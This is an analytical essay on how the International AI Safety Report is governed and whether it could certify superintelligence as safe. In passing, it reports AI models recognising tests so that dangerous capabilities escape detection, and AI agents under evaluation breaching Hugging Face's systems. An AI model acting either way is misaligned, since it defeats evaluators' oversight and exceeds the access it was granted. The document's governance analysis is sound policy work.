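# Governance and Independence of the International AI Safety Report

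## The Report and the question of who would certify superintelligence

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. More than 100 experts contribute to it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition so far and has the final say over the text. An Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN, comments on drafts. Most of the secretariat, which organises the work, comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The writers do not recommend policies.

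In October 2025 a large group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. If governments ever adopted such a prohibition, someone would have to declare that scientists had reached that agreement. The Report's writers are obvious candidates, since governments already use the Report to learn what AI scientists agree on. But nobody has given them that job, which is very different from the one they do now.

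### Origin and editions

The Report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's page *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), 30 nations agreed there to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver the Report and supplied a secretariat from AISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. British officials first announced the project as the "State of the Science Report" and then, according to the notice *30 countries to contribute to International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, renamed it. It has had its present title since January 2025.

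There have been five publications:

- The interim report of 17 May 2024 was a first review of the research, in time for the AI summit in Seoul.
- The first full edition, of 29 January 2025, covered what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers and governments can reduce them. Its writers presented it at the Paris summit that February.
- The First Key Update, of October 2025, was a short supplement on new capabilities, chiefly those of "reasoning" models that work through intermediate steps before they answer, and on what these mean for monitoring and control.
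- The Second Key Update, of November 2025, was another short supplement, on technical safeguards and risk management.
- The second full edition, of February 2026, appeared ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India. It has a narrower scope: "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities.

The Report's 2025 edition covered a wider range of subjects, including bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) leaves those mostly to other assessments and keeps the subjects where the evidence is thinnest and the possible harm largest, including loss of control over AI systems. This brings the Report closer to what a judge of superintelligence would need to know about, although its writers' task has not changed.

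The Report's purpose is deliberately modest. It gives governments a shared set of facts and leaves them to decide what to do, which they may still disagree about. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank that held a workshop on international AI assessments, compared this to climate change, where a shared scientific picture was an important first step toward collective action.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

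The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, organised the call for a prohibition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates it to 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a single sentence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence, not lifted before there is":

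1. first, "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"; and
2. second, "strong public buy-in".

Bengio signed the statement, whose page shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The early signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell to the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the broadcaster Steve Bannon.

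The page contains the sentence, a paragraph of context, a signature count and an email address for corrections. Nothing on it identifies who would decide that the two conditions hold. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), doesn't either, though it quotes more than a dozen signatories at some length. Russell comes closest to describing a mechanism when he calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Such requirements normally come with an inspector, but he doesn't say who it would be.

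The omission is reasonable in a one-sentence petition, whose organisers wanted as many people as possible to agree with it. It becomes a problem once someone tries to turn the sentence into law, because the first condition is hard to apply as written. It leaves open how many scientists make a consensus "broad", whether they have to be AI researchers, and whether those who work for AI companies count. The experts would also have to agree that superintelligence *will be* developed safely, which is partly a claim about technical methods and partly a forecast about how particular companies will behave. A scientist might believe that a safe method exists but doubt that a given company would follow it.

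Polls, elections or votes in parliament can measure the second condition, public buy-in, but a panel of AI scientists has no special insight into it. Hardin cites a US poll in which 64% of respondents thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. That figure measures support for the first condition and gives little indication of whether the public would accept the technology once scientists were satisfied. If the Report had any role in certification, it would therefore concern only the scientific consensus.

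### Has anyone proposed the Report as judge?

Nobody seems to have proposed that the Report certify superintelligence. The idea is worth examining because it follows from the statement's wording and the Report's existence, but it should not be attributed to the statement's signatories or the Report's writers.

In the closest published discussion, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues against a smaller version of the idea, in which AI scientists would use the Report to form a consensus for governments. He defines scientific consensus as general agreement among a field's experts, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time, and distinguishes forming a consensus from producing evidence and synthesising it. Bommasani, a member of the Report's writing group, considers it the best synthesis available but thinks it should remain a synthesis, because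 producing it already takes more than a hundred people many months. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, lead the forming of consensus instead.

His objection is about workload, though, and it only rules out asking the Report's writers to *create* a consensus. He is happy for them to pass on a consensus that scientists have reached elsewhere, as they already do. Suppose a government had adopted the statement's prohibition, and the writers reported in a future edition that most experts now believe superintelligence can be developed safely. Ministers who wanted to lift the prohibition could cite this and say the condition had been met. The Report's writers would then have acted as judges without being appointed, and without any of the rules a judge should follow. This is speculation, but it could happen without any change to the Report's mandate, which is the best reason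 to think about the question early.

People who have gone on to design institutions for controlling advanced AI have looked beyond the Report for a certifier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the statement and drafts a treaty to show what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice. An Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, and coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The scientists who write assessments would have no seat on the council. By the draft's estimate, the halt could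 last decades, and the council would hold the question open during that time.

The statement's organisers have since asked for something more conventional. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), writing as head of the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to set up licensing that would require AI companies to guarantee that their systems are controllable and safe before developing them and again before releasing them. Political leaders have moved more slowly in the same direction, in two texts that do not mention the Report. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by 22 leaders and ministers in September 2026, asks UN member states to explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed by nine heads of state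 or government and nine companies on 9 November, relies on safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third parties evaluating the models.

### A scientific assessment and a certification

Scientific assessment here means a review of existing evidence that sets out what is known, disputed and unknown. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a specific thing meets a stated requirement, and others may act on that statement. Ordinary medicines go through both assessment and certification.

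Suppose researchers want to know whether a blood-pressure drug works. They collect all the trials they can find, judge how well each was run, and combine the results. They might conclude that the drug lowers blood pressure by a useful amount on average, that the evidence for elderly patients is weak, and that two trials of side effects contradict each other. If doctors, insurers and patients read the published review and make different decisions, the researchers have done nothing wrong.

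The manufacturer then applies for a licence to sell the drug. The regulator's officials have to answer a narrower question, which is whether this company may sell this product, at this dose, for this condition. They can demand data that the company never published, and they can inspect the factory. Researchers can report in a review that two trials contradict each other, but officials deciding on a licence must approve it, refuse it, or order another trial. If they approve it, pharmacies can stock the drug, and the officials can withdraw the licence if patients start to come to harm. The officials may well have read the researchers' review, but the review alone does not entitle anyone to sell the drug.

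Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe the second edition of the Report as a synthesis of existing research. It addresses what they call the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The Report can describe this dilemma without resolving it, but anyone certifying superintelligence would have to choose between acting early and waiting for more evidence.

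Safety testing shows the difference between assessment and certification. The Report's second edition finds that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. This finding is valuable in an assessment, but it leaves a certifier with a practical problem, because a model that has passed all its tests might be safe or might have recognised them. To find out, the certifier would need access to the model and probably to the developer's internal records, and would need the authority to refuse certification if the answer stayed unclear. The Report carries no such authority. Even in Britain, whose government hosts the Report's secretariat, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims and a "power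 to stop" among the gaps in regulation.

The Report's second edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it, although the chair bears ultimate responsibility for it. This is sensible for a document with over 100 contributors who disagree about a good deal, but it would defeat the purpose of a safety certificate, which is useful only because someone identifiable vouches for its claim.

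The statement's first condition is awkward because it falls between assessment and licensing. Whether there is broad scientific consensus sounds like a question for an assessment, which would survey scientists' views and report them. But a yes would work as a licence, because it would help to lift a legal prohibition. It would also cover a whole technology, whereas a drug regulator approves one product from one company. A general verdict that superintelligence can be built safely would provide very little evidence about whether the next company to try would manage it.

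An assessment made now would give a discouraging answer anyway. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025, also writes assessments. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That leaves time to settle who should judge before anyone can plausibly claim that the condition is met.

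### Three senses of independence

Everyone seems to agree that whoever judges should be independent, probably because "independent" can mean several things, three of which matter here.

Independence of appointment depends on who chooses a person for the role and who can remove them. People often overlook removal. In many countries politicians choose the judges, who can still rule against them because judges are very hard to dismiss. A chair whom a minister can decline to reappoint next year is in a weaker position, even if the minister never mentions that possibility.

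A person's financial independence depends on who pays their salary, what holdings they have, and who funds the staff, office and research institute they run. An unpaid adviser can still depend heavily on a funder who keeps the adviser's laboratory open.

Independence of opinion depends on what a person has already said about the question or has at stake in the answer. Even an honest person would find it hard to certify that superintelligence can be controlled after ten years of arguing in public that it cannot, or to refuse certification when their own research programme promises to make it controllable.

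A person can have one kind of independence and lack another. A retired engineer with a good pension and no employer might have published a book whose title takes a firm position on AI, while a civil servant who has never expressed a view on AI might be appointed and paid by a government with a large stake in an AI company.

When the Report's writers and sponsors describe it as independent, they are mostly making a claim about who controlled the text. The second edition's writers state that they had full discretion over its content, and the UK government's page for the first edition rules out any industry or government influence over its content. Even if these claims are entirely true, they leave open who chose the writers, who paid for the work, and what the writers believed before they started.

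This is tolerable for an assessment. A sceptical reader can read the cited studies and check whether the assessment summarises them fairly, and a large team with mixed views will catch some of its members' biases. Readers could check much less of a certificate, because part of the evidence behind it would be a company's confidential data. They would have to trust the certifier, so all three kinds of independence matter more.

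Independence of opinion is the hardest kind to secure. Rules can set terms of office and allow a funder to be replaced, but anyone who understands advanced AI well enough to judge it has almost certainly said something about its dangers. Excluding everyone who has done so would rule out most of the people worth asking.

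## How the Report is governed

The Report has had written rules since 1 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: Principles and Procedures* (2024) sets them out in 33 short numbered paragraphs. According to the UK government's page for the first edition, the chair and the advisory panel agreed on them.

The first eleven paragraphs set out aims and principles, most of which would suit any careful literature review. The writers should draw on people with a range of views, cite only high-quality sources (though not always peer-reviewed ones, because the field moves too fast) and admit the limits of the evidence. Two principles matter more for certification. Paragraph 8 requires the writers to state clearly where experts agree, and where and why they don't. Paragraph 11 rules out policy recommendations.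 So the writers could report that scientists now agreed superintelligence could be built safely, but could not advise ministers to lift a prohibition. The rules don't cover what should happen if that finding alone lifted the prohibition, presumably because nobody in early 2024 was thinking of the Report as a trigger for anything.

### What each body does

The chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the Report and the final say on its scope, the membership of the writing group, and its content, including the wording of the final version. The advisory panel advises him on all of these but cannot overrule him.

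The power to set the Report's scope is easily underrated. In the foreword to the second edition by Bengio and colleagues, the chair explains that the team narrowed the Report to emerging risks after "extensive consultation". This decision determined which subjects governments would read about in the Report. A nominee whose government cared mostly about copyright could have objected to any part of the draft and still not got a section on copyright.

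The chair also appoints the writing group, which drafts the text, and the senior advisers, established researchers who give the writers direction and support. Governments nominate none of these people. The second edition lists 33 writers, including two lead writers and three chapter leads, and 24 senior advisers, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's procurement notice, *International Resource* (2025), calls it "essential" that the writers are accountable to Bengio as chair. It gives this as a reason for hiring them through Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that he founded. The notice also lists more duties for the chair than the 2024 rules do. These include convening the panel, which the rules assign to the secretariat, and leading the promotion of the Report to policymakers, at summits and in the media.

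Governments comment on drafts of the Report through an advisory panel. Under the 2024 rules, each nation that attended the Bletchley summit nominates one member, as does the UN. The OECD and the EU had joined by July 2025. The panel must meet at least twice while the writers are working on a Report. The chair runs these meetings, even though the panel is commenting on his own draft. There is no quorum and no vote. The membership is supposed to be re-evaluated after each summit, but the rules do not specify by whom. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists 29 nations, one fewer than the July 2025 list, because the United States is missing.

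The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists a duty that is not in the 2024 rules, which is that panel members "will share and promote the findings" in their own countries. This makes sense for a document meant to build a shared understanding of the science. It would be odd in a body meant to check a safety certificate, because the checkers would be under a standing duty to promote the result.

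The secretariat has the longest list of tasks but makes no decisions and has no authority over the content. Its staff form the panel by approaching governments, convene it, collate the members' comments and coordinate the edits that follow. They also handle the paperwork of recruiting writers and advise the chair on whom to pick and how to make the text suitable for a policy audience. But collating comments from some 30 countries and organisations gives the secretariat some influence over which comments the chair spends his time on, and the rules do not oblige it to pass on every comment in full or to publish any of them.

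Someone has to do this work, and any host country's officials would be in the same position. But in July 2025 the UK's nominee was the chief scientific adviser of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to which AISI then belonged. Other governments were therefore sending their comments to a secretariat run largely from the department where the British nominee worked.

### An objection from draft to print

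Three of the 33 paragraphs deal with disputes, and an invented example is the easiest way to see how they work.

The writers are drafting the section on loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. They write, "Some experts think that developers could lose control of a highly capable AI agent within ten years." A panel member wants the sentence removed because she thinks it gives a minority view too much prominence and that the ten-year figure is based on one weak survey.

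A panel member who objects to a claim can send her comment to the secretariat or raise it at a panel meeting. If she has evidence, she can also cite the rules. Paragraph 8 obliges the writers to present disagreement among experts objectively, and paragraph 10 obliges them to acknowledge the limits of what they cite. They might add a study that supports her, or replace a disputed ten-year figure with a statement that experts disagree about the timing. Most objections to a scientific text probably lead to a more accurate sentence like this.

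But she still isn't satisfied, and another country's nominee has complained that the sentence is too mild. Under paragraph 31, the chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel members to a consensus. They choose the method, which could be another meeting, phone calls or a new draft by email. If the members still disagree after the panel has met, the chair makes the final decision under paragraph 32. He can keep the sentence even if most of the panel wants it deleted, or delete it even if she is the only one who objects.

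If the chair keeps text that a panel member objects to, the panel still receives a near-final version of the Report, and paragraph 33 entitles her to a dissent note, which records her disagreement in a footnote or an appendix. This is her last formal option, as she cannot delay publication or appeal to anyone above the chair, and he does not have to give her his reasons. She can still criticise the Report in public, and her government can publish its own view, since it has not signed or approved anything.

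Readers of the printed Report would see the sentence and her note, but not whether six other members had dropped the same objection or why the chair thought she was wrong. The rules also don't specify who writes the note or how long it can be, so she would presumably negotiate both with the secretariat.

Giving the chair the final say is a good way to finish a literature review on time. No single government can weaken the text by withholding its approval, and the chair cannot omit a government's disagreement if its nominee wants it on the record. But the same procedure would apply to a sentence about whether experts agree that superintelligence can be built safely, and the chair's reading of expert opinion would stand however many panel members disputed it.

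Only panel members can have a dissent note, so a writer or senior adviser who thinks the chair got a sentence wrong has no right to a footnote. They have to rely on the general disclaimer that the Report doesn't necessarily represent any contributor's views. The dissent procedure covers disagreements about "content", which the rules list separately from scope, so a member who thinks the Report left out a whole subject may have no formal way to record that objection.

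### How the 2026 edition worked

The second edition kept the basic arrangement from 2024 and added to it. Outside specialists first reviewed early drafts. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society for a second round of review. The writers and the chair considered the comments and incorporated those they thought appropriate.

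This order puts the panel member in the example at a disadvantage. She would first see the sentence on loss of control in the consolidated draft, after specialists had reviewed it and the writers had more reason to defend it. She would also comment at the same stage as the companies the Report is about. The 18 industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, although the 2024 rules do not provide for industry reviewers. Companies have no right to a dissent note, and nobody had to accept their suggestions. Asking them for corrections is sensible, since they know things about their models that outsiders don't. But the Report gives only their names, so a reader can't tell what changes they asked for or which were made.

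Few people know AI safety well, and most of them know each other. Of the roughly 30 civil society organisations that reviewed the Report, five also had someone on the writing team, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute.

The second edition also describes the panel's role more narrowly than the 2024 rules, under which the panel advises the chair on the Report's content. It adds that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the Report nor the panel endorses any policy or regulatory approach. This protects governments, because their nominees can comment on a draft without committing their government to its conclusions. It also protects the writers, who can set aside comments that look political. In practice, technical and political comments are hard to tell apart. A nominee might write that some evidence is too weak to mention because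 she thinks it is, or because her government finds it inconvenient.

Citing the Report as the agreed position of 30 countries would therefore be a mistake. PR Newswire's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), describes the edition as "backed by" the panel. A hurried reader could take that to mean that the governments had approved it, but their nominees had only commented on it.

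The Report's descriptions of who controlled the text are inconsistent. Under the 2024 rules, the chair has the final decision. According to the second edition, the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion" under the chair's leadership. In the abstract that accompanies it online, Bengio and his co-authors first mention more than 100 contributing experts and then write that "these independent experts collectively had full discretion", which seems to include all of them. All three descriptions could be accurate if the chair and the writers never seriously disagreed that year, but only the 2024 rules provide a way to settle a disagreement. A certificate would need a more precise account of who had control than "collectively".

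Governments have their own part of the Report, two forewords that follow the chair's. One is by the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, and the other is by the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, whose country was about to host the next summit. Vaishnaw calls the responsible openness of AI models and fair access to computing power and data "essential". These are reasonable policy positions, though the Report's writers are not allowed to take policy positions themselves. Readers are unlikely to confuse a minister's foreword with the scientific text, but the forewords are a reminder that the host governments benefit from the Report.

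The secretariat is split between AISI and Mila. The second edition lists nine staff from AISI and five from Mila, and all except one of the AISI staff were already listed in the Second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which came out the previous November. The 2024 rules neither require nor forbid this split. It makes the Report less purely British, but it also means that some of the secretariat staff who collect objections to the chair's text come from the institute that he founded and that employs the writers. The panel member's comment would pass through British officials and the chair's colleagues, none of whom would answer to the other governments.

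The British state also owns the Report. The second edition carries the notice "Crown owned 2026" and a report number in DSIT's series. The 2024 rules had provided for Crown copyright only in the first two publications, but the practice continued. Ownership gives the government limited control, because the edition appeared under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy, translate, adapt or sell the text if they credit the source and don't imply official endorsement. Ministers could not withdraw a chapter they disliked from circulation. Ownership is more likely to matter if the Report moves to a new host, which could reprint the old editions without asking but would presumably need British cooperation to present itself as the official successor.

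### Gaps in the rules

The 2024 rules were meant to be temporary. Paragraph 14 calls for a review and an update before any further reports. Paragraph 15 limits everything after it to "the first two iterations of the first report", meaning the interim report and the first full edition. This limit applies to paragraphs 16 to 33, which contain the chair's powers, the panel, the secretariat and the procedure for disputes. Read literally, those paragraphs do not cover anything published since, including the two key updates and the second edition.

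There is no public sign that the review took place. The rules are on a UK government page, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), with an update log that runs to July 2025, when work on the second edition was well under way. The log's only two entries are the original publication and a new list of panel members. The chair and the panel may have revised the rules in private, or posted a new version on the Report's own website, which replaced the government's page as its home in 2025. But the second edition's account of its process contains no reference to new rules.

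People seem to have carried on as if the old principles still applied. In mid-2025 the government's page still described them as governing the Report and mentioned that nominees could have dissenting views noted. If a panel member had asked for a dissent note in 2026, the chair would almost certainly have agreed, because refusing would have been embarrassing, but she would have depended on his goodwill, since no published rule covered her. This is a minor administrative failing for a literature review. It would be serious in certification, where a company that had been refused would look for this kind of defect to challenge the decision.

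The confidentiality exception is another weak point. Paragraph 3 requires an open and publicly known process, "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". The rules do not specify which governments can invoke this exception, who decides whether a claim is justified, or whether readers must be told that something is missing. The exception does little harm at present because the Report synthesises mostly public research. A certifier would depend far more on confidential material, some of which AISI or its counterparts abroad would want to keep secret, so the exception could cover most of the certifier's evidence.

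The rules also don't cover how the chair is chosen, how long he serves or who can remove him. A minister appointed Bengio directly. Paragraph 7 calls for transparency about contributors' interests, but there is no procedure for declaring them and no rule on when someone should step aside.

### The position in December 2026

It is unclear who is in charge of the Report now. The government's page for the first edition had Bengio continuing as chair "for 2025". According to the procurement notice of April 2025, the Secretary of State had agreed to extend his appointment by a further 12 months so that he could deliver the 2025/2026 Report, which he did in February 2026. Mila's contract to supply the writers ended on 31 March, according to the award notice on Find a Tender, the UK's public procurement site. The government does not appear to have published a later extension or a new contract, so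 his term has probably run out. However, a minister may have renewed it without an announcement, or Bengio may be carrying on informally until someone decides what happens next.

There is also no procurement notice for a third edition. Officials published the notice for the second about ten months before the Report came out, so on the same schedule a third edition due in February 2027 would have needed one around April 2026. Its absence is fairly good evidence that nobody is preparing a third edition in the same way. It is weaker evidence that there will be no third edition, since another funder could pay for it or the timetable could slip. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio stressed the importance of independent scientific assessments at a session on the Report during the Indian summit and pledged his continued support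 for them, which falls well short of announcing a new edition.

In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Responsibility for AI strategy moved there too. A new AI Taskforce will drive that strategy, partly to unlock AI's potential for growth. The fact sheet does not mention the Report or its secretariat, but both have presumably moved with AISI.

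The change may not make much difference day to day, since AISI was always part of a government that wanted more AI investment. But the department whose minister appointed and reappointed the chair no longer exists, so a different minister would have to decide who chairs a third edition. The second edition's contact address is at the old department. If the secretariat's staff are still in AISI, they now work in the same department as the people in charge of British AI strategy, which won't reassure governments that already thought the Report was too British.

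The UK agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". The published commitment doesn't include a deadline, criteria for suitability or a procedure for choosing a home. Nearly two years later, no agreement on a home has been made public, and the second edition came out under the same British arrangements as the first.

The idea of a permanent home is older than that commitment. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment recommended an annual assessment of the risks of advanced AI. Independent scientists would lead it, much as they do the British-led one, but more countries would be involved and a permanent institution would support it. Carnegie also proposed a separate, broader UN process. The UN could run both, but Carnegie warned that putting them under one organisation could make the narrower assessment slower and less focused.

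The UN has since become the most obvious candidate. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair its own panel on AI, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The Report's second edition narrowed its scope partly to avoid duplicating this panel's work, leaving AI's broader effects to the panel and others.

That division of labour lasted about seven months. On 21 September 2026 the UN panel published its first thematic brief, on loss of control, which is one of the Report's core subjects. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes how, that summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents. Its members also separated what the incident showed from what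 might happen later, and did not predict a severe loss of control. The brief reads much like a short update the Report's writers might have published, and it appeared within months of the event.

If the UN panel can cover frontier risks this quickly, governments have less reason to pay for a second body that does the same work under the same scientist. They might merge the two or let the Report lapse. There is also a case for keeping both, because the Report's chair can pick specialist writers and overrule nominees without the General Assembly's approval. The countries that agreed to look for a home for the Report have not said publicly which option they prefer.

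## The case for scientists working under a strong chair

Anyone who wants the Report to survive alongside the UN panel has to explain what it does better. Scientists draft the Report, one of them has the last word, and governments can comment but can't change the text. The Report's defenders think this produces a franker and more up-to-date account of the evidence than governments could negotiate among themselves.

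One advantage of a strong chair is that somebody is responsible for the report. Readers can blame Bengio for a slanted chapter, whereas nobody in particular would be to blame for a vague sentence that thirty governments had bargained over. Bengio also has a considerable reputation to lose. In Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), a transcript from the Indian summit, the moderator introduces him as the most cited living scientist. Since the rules contain no way to remove him, his reputation is the main check on him.

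Governments also can't tone the findings down. The Irish nominee to the advisory panel published a brief dissent to the 2024 interim report, which "noted concern that the general tone of the report is excessively negative". *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), mentions the dissent as a sign of how narrow the interim report was. Defenders of the strong-chair model could cite it as a success, because if governments had had to approve the text, the complaint might have produced a milder report, and readers would never have known that anyone had asked for one.

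The Report's technical depth comes partly from its writers, whom the chair picks for their expertise, and partly from its host. AISI's director, Adam Beaumont, told another session at the summit, which Digital Watch transcribed, that the institute has about 100 research staff. Pouget and colleagues thought AISI's knowledge had significantly helped the first Report and doubted that the UN could match that knowledge. They also thought that independent scientists could attempt forecasts, which governments would be tempted to politicise because nobody can look up how likely a future event is. The second edition, by Bengio and colleagues, supports this view. It uses research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to set out scenarios for AI up to 2030.

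One argument for a strong chair is speed. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) cites a study of the longest software tasks that the best AI systems could complete half the time. Between January and August 2025, these grew from tasks that would take a person about 40 minutes to tasks that would take over two hours. By the end of the summer, a minister who relied on the January edition would have underestimated this ability by a factor of three. The writers therefore added the two Key Updates, which came out six weeks apart, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). Bommasani points out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, has prepared six assessment reports in 37 years.

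### The Carnegie proposal

In August 2024, before either the UN panel or the Report's first full edition existed, Pouget and colleagues published the fullest argument for keeping a separate, scientist-led assessment. It presented their conclusions from a private workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held that July on what should follow the British-led Report.

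They started by observing that governments have several goals for an assessment of AI, and that these goals conflict. Involving more countries makes them more likely to act on the findings but slows the work. Covering more subjects attracts governments that care more about jobs or access to technology than about extreme risks, but gives everyone more to argue about. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes the assessment more rigorous but leaves out the latest data, much of which AI companies keep private.

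Pouget and colleagues therefore wanted two separate assessments. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved. A separate international body would produce a narrow annual one on advanced AI. Independent academics would have editorial control of the annual assessment, and policymakers might only endorse the questions it covered.

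Pouget and colleagues had two main reasons for not giving both jobs to the UN. Its staff would have to cover so many subjects that they would struggle to study the most technical one in depth, and the politics of the broad assessment could influence the narrow one. If the scientists had to wait for a UN negotiation before publishing, they would lose months, and officials might press them to make their findings match what governments had agreed. However, Pouget and colleagues thought that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable option.

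They did not find an ideal host for the narrow assessment. They rated the OECD strong on competence but only middling on independence and global reach. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific organisations worldwide, did well on independence and reach, but its funding was less secure. The network of government AI safety institutes seemed the natural successor to the British arrangement, but it represented a small group of mostly rich countries.

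The paper makes a good case for independent scientists but a weaker one for a strong chair. Pouget and colleagues listed the chair's full editorial control among the Report's limitations, and their proposal would give control to a group. They also weren't complete outsiders. Two of the 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, are listed as writers of the 2026 edition, which the Carnegie Endowment reviewed.

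### What the UN did instead

The UN did not follow the Carnegie plan. According to its *FAQ*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and their findings need no UN approval. Their remit covers opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel is close to the scientist-led UN process that Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They feared that such a process would dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

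Robert Trager, a core contributor to the Carnegie paper, had meanwhile helped draft a compromise. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested that experts write a yearly report and a council of 40 countries approve it. The council could change the text only by a two-thirds majority, but any member could add a dissenting footnote. The General Assembly left out the council's veto and let the experts publish on their own authority.

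So far the UN panel has been quick. Its members first met on 3 March 2026, published a preliminary report within four months, on 1 July, and published a brief on the Hugging Face breach in September. The Report's writers do not appear to have published anything since February. The panel has 40 members and two co-chairs, yet it has worked at the speed that the Report's defenders attribute to having a strong chair.

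This is probably because neither body has to wait for governments to approve its text. If so, speed is an argument for independent scientists in general, and it doesn't matter much whether one of them has the last word. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and had already been through the process twice, and the United Nations released the September brief as an "advance unedited version" about a single incident.

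It is harder to tell whether the UN panel has lost focus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI set out preliminary findings in seven areas, including agriculture, human rights and child safety. Its central warning was still that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, so covering other subjects does not seem to have distracted it from risk. But the same 40 people cover all seven areas, and one report and one brief are little evidence.

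*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on modelling AI risk were still asking how to shield an assessment body from commercial and geopolitical pressure without losing the legitimacy that comes from broad participation. They thought this problem was at least as much political as technical.

### Who wrote the 2026 edition

Defenders of the Report also claim that its contributors hold a wide range of views. This matters especially if one person has the last word, because colleagues who disagree with him are the most likely to notice his mistakes. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) quotes Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist who worked on both full editions, as saying that the experts have "wildly different opinions".

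The 2026 list of senior advisers supports his claim. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao signed the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Hinton, Zhang and the chair signed both that statement and the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

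On the other side are Kapoor, one of the writers, and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will spread through society much as earlier technologies did. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes their view by comparing AI to electricity. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that, if they are right, drastic measures premised on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse. They say governments should instead reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

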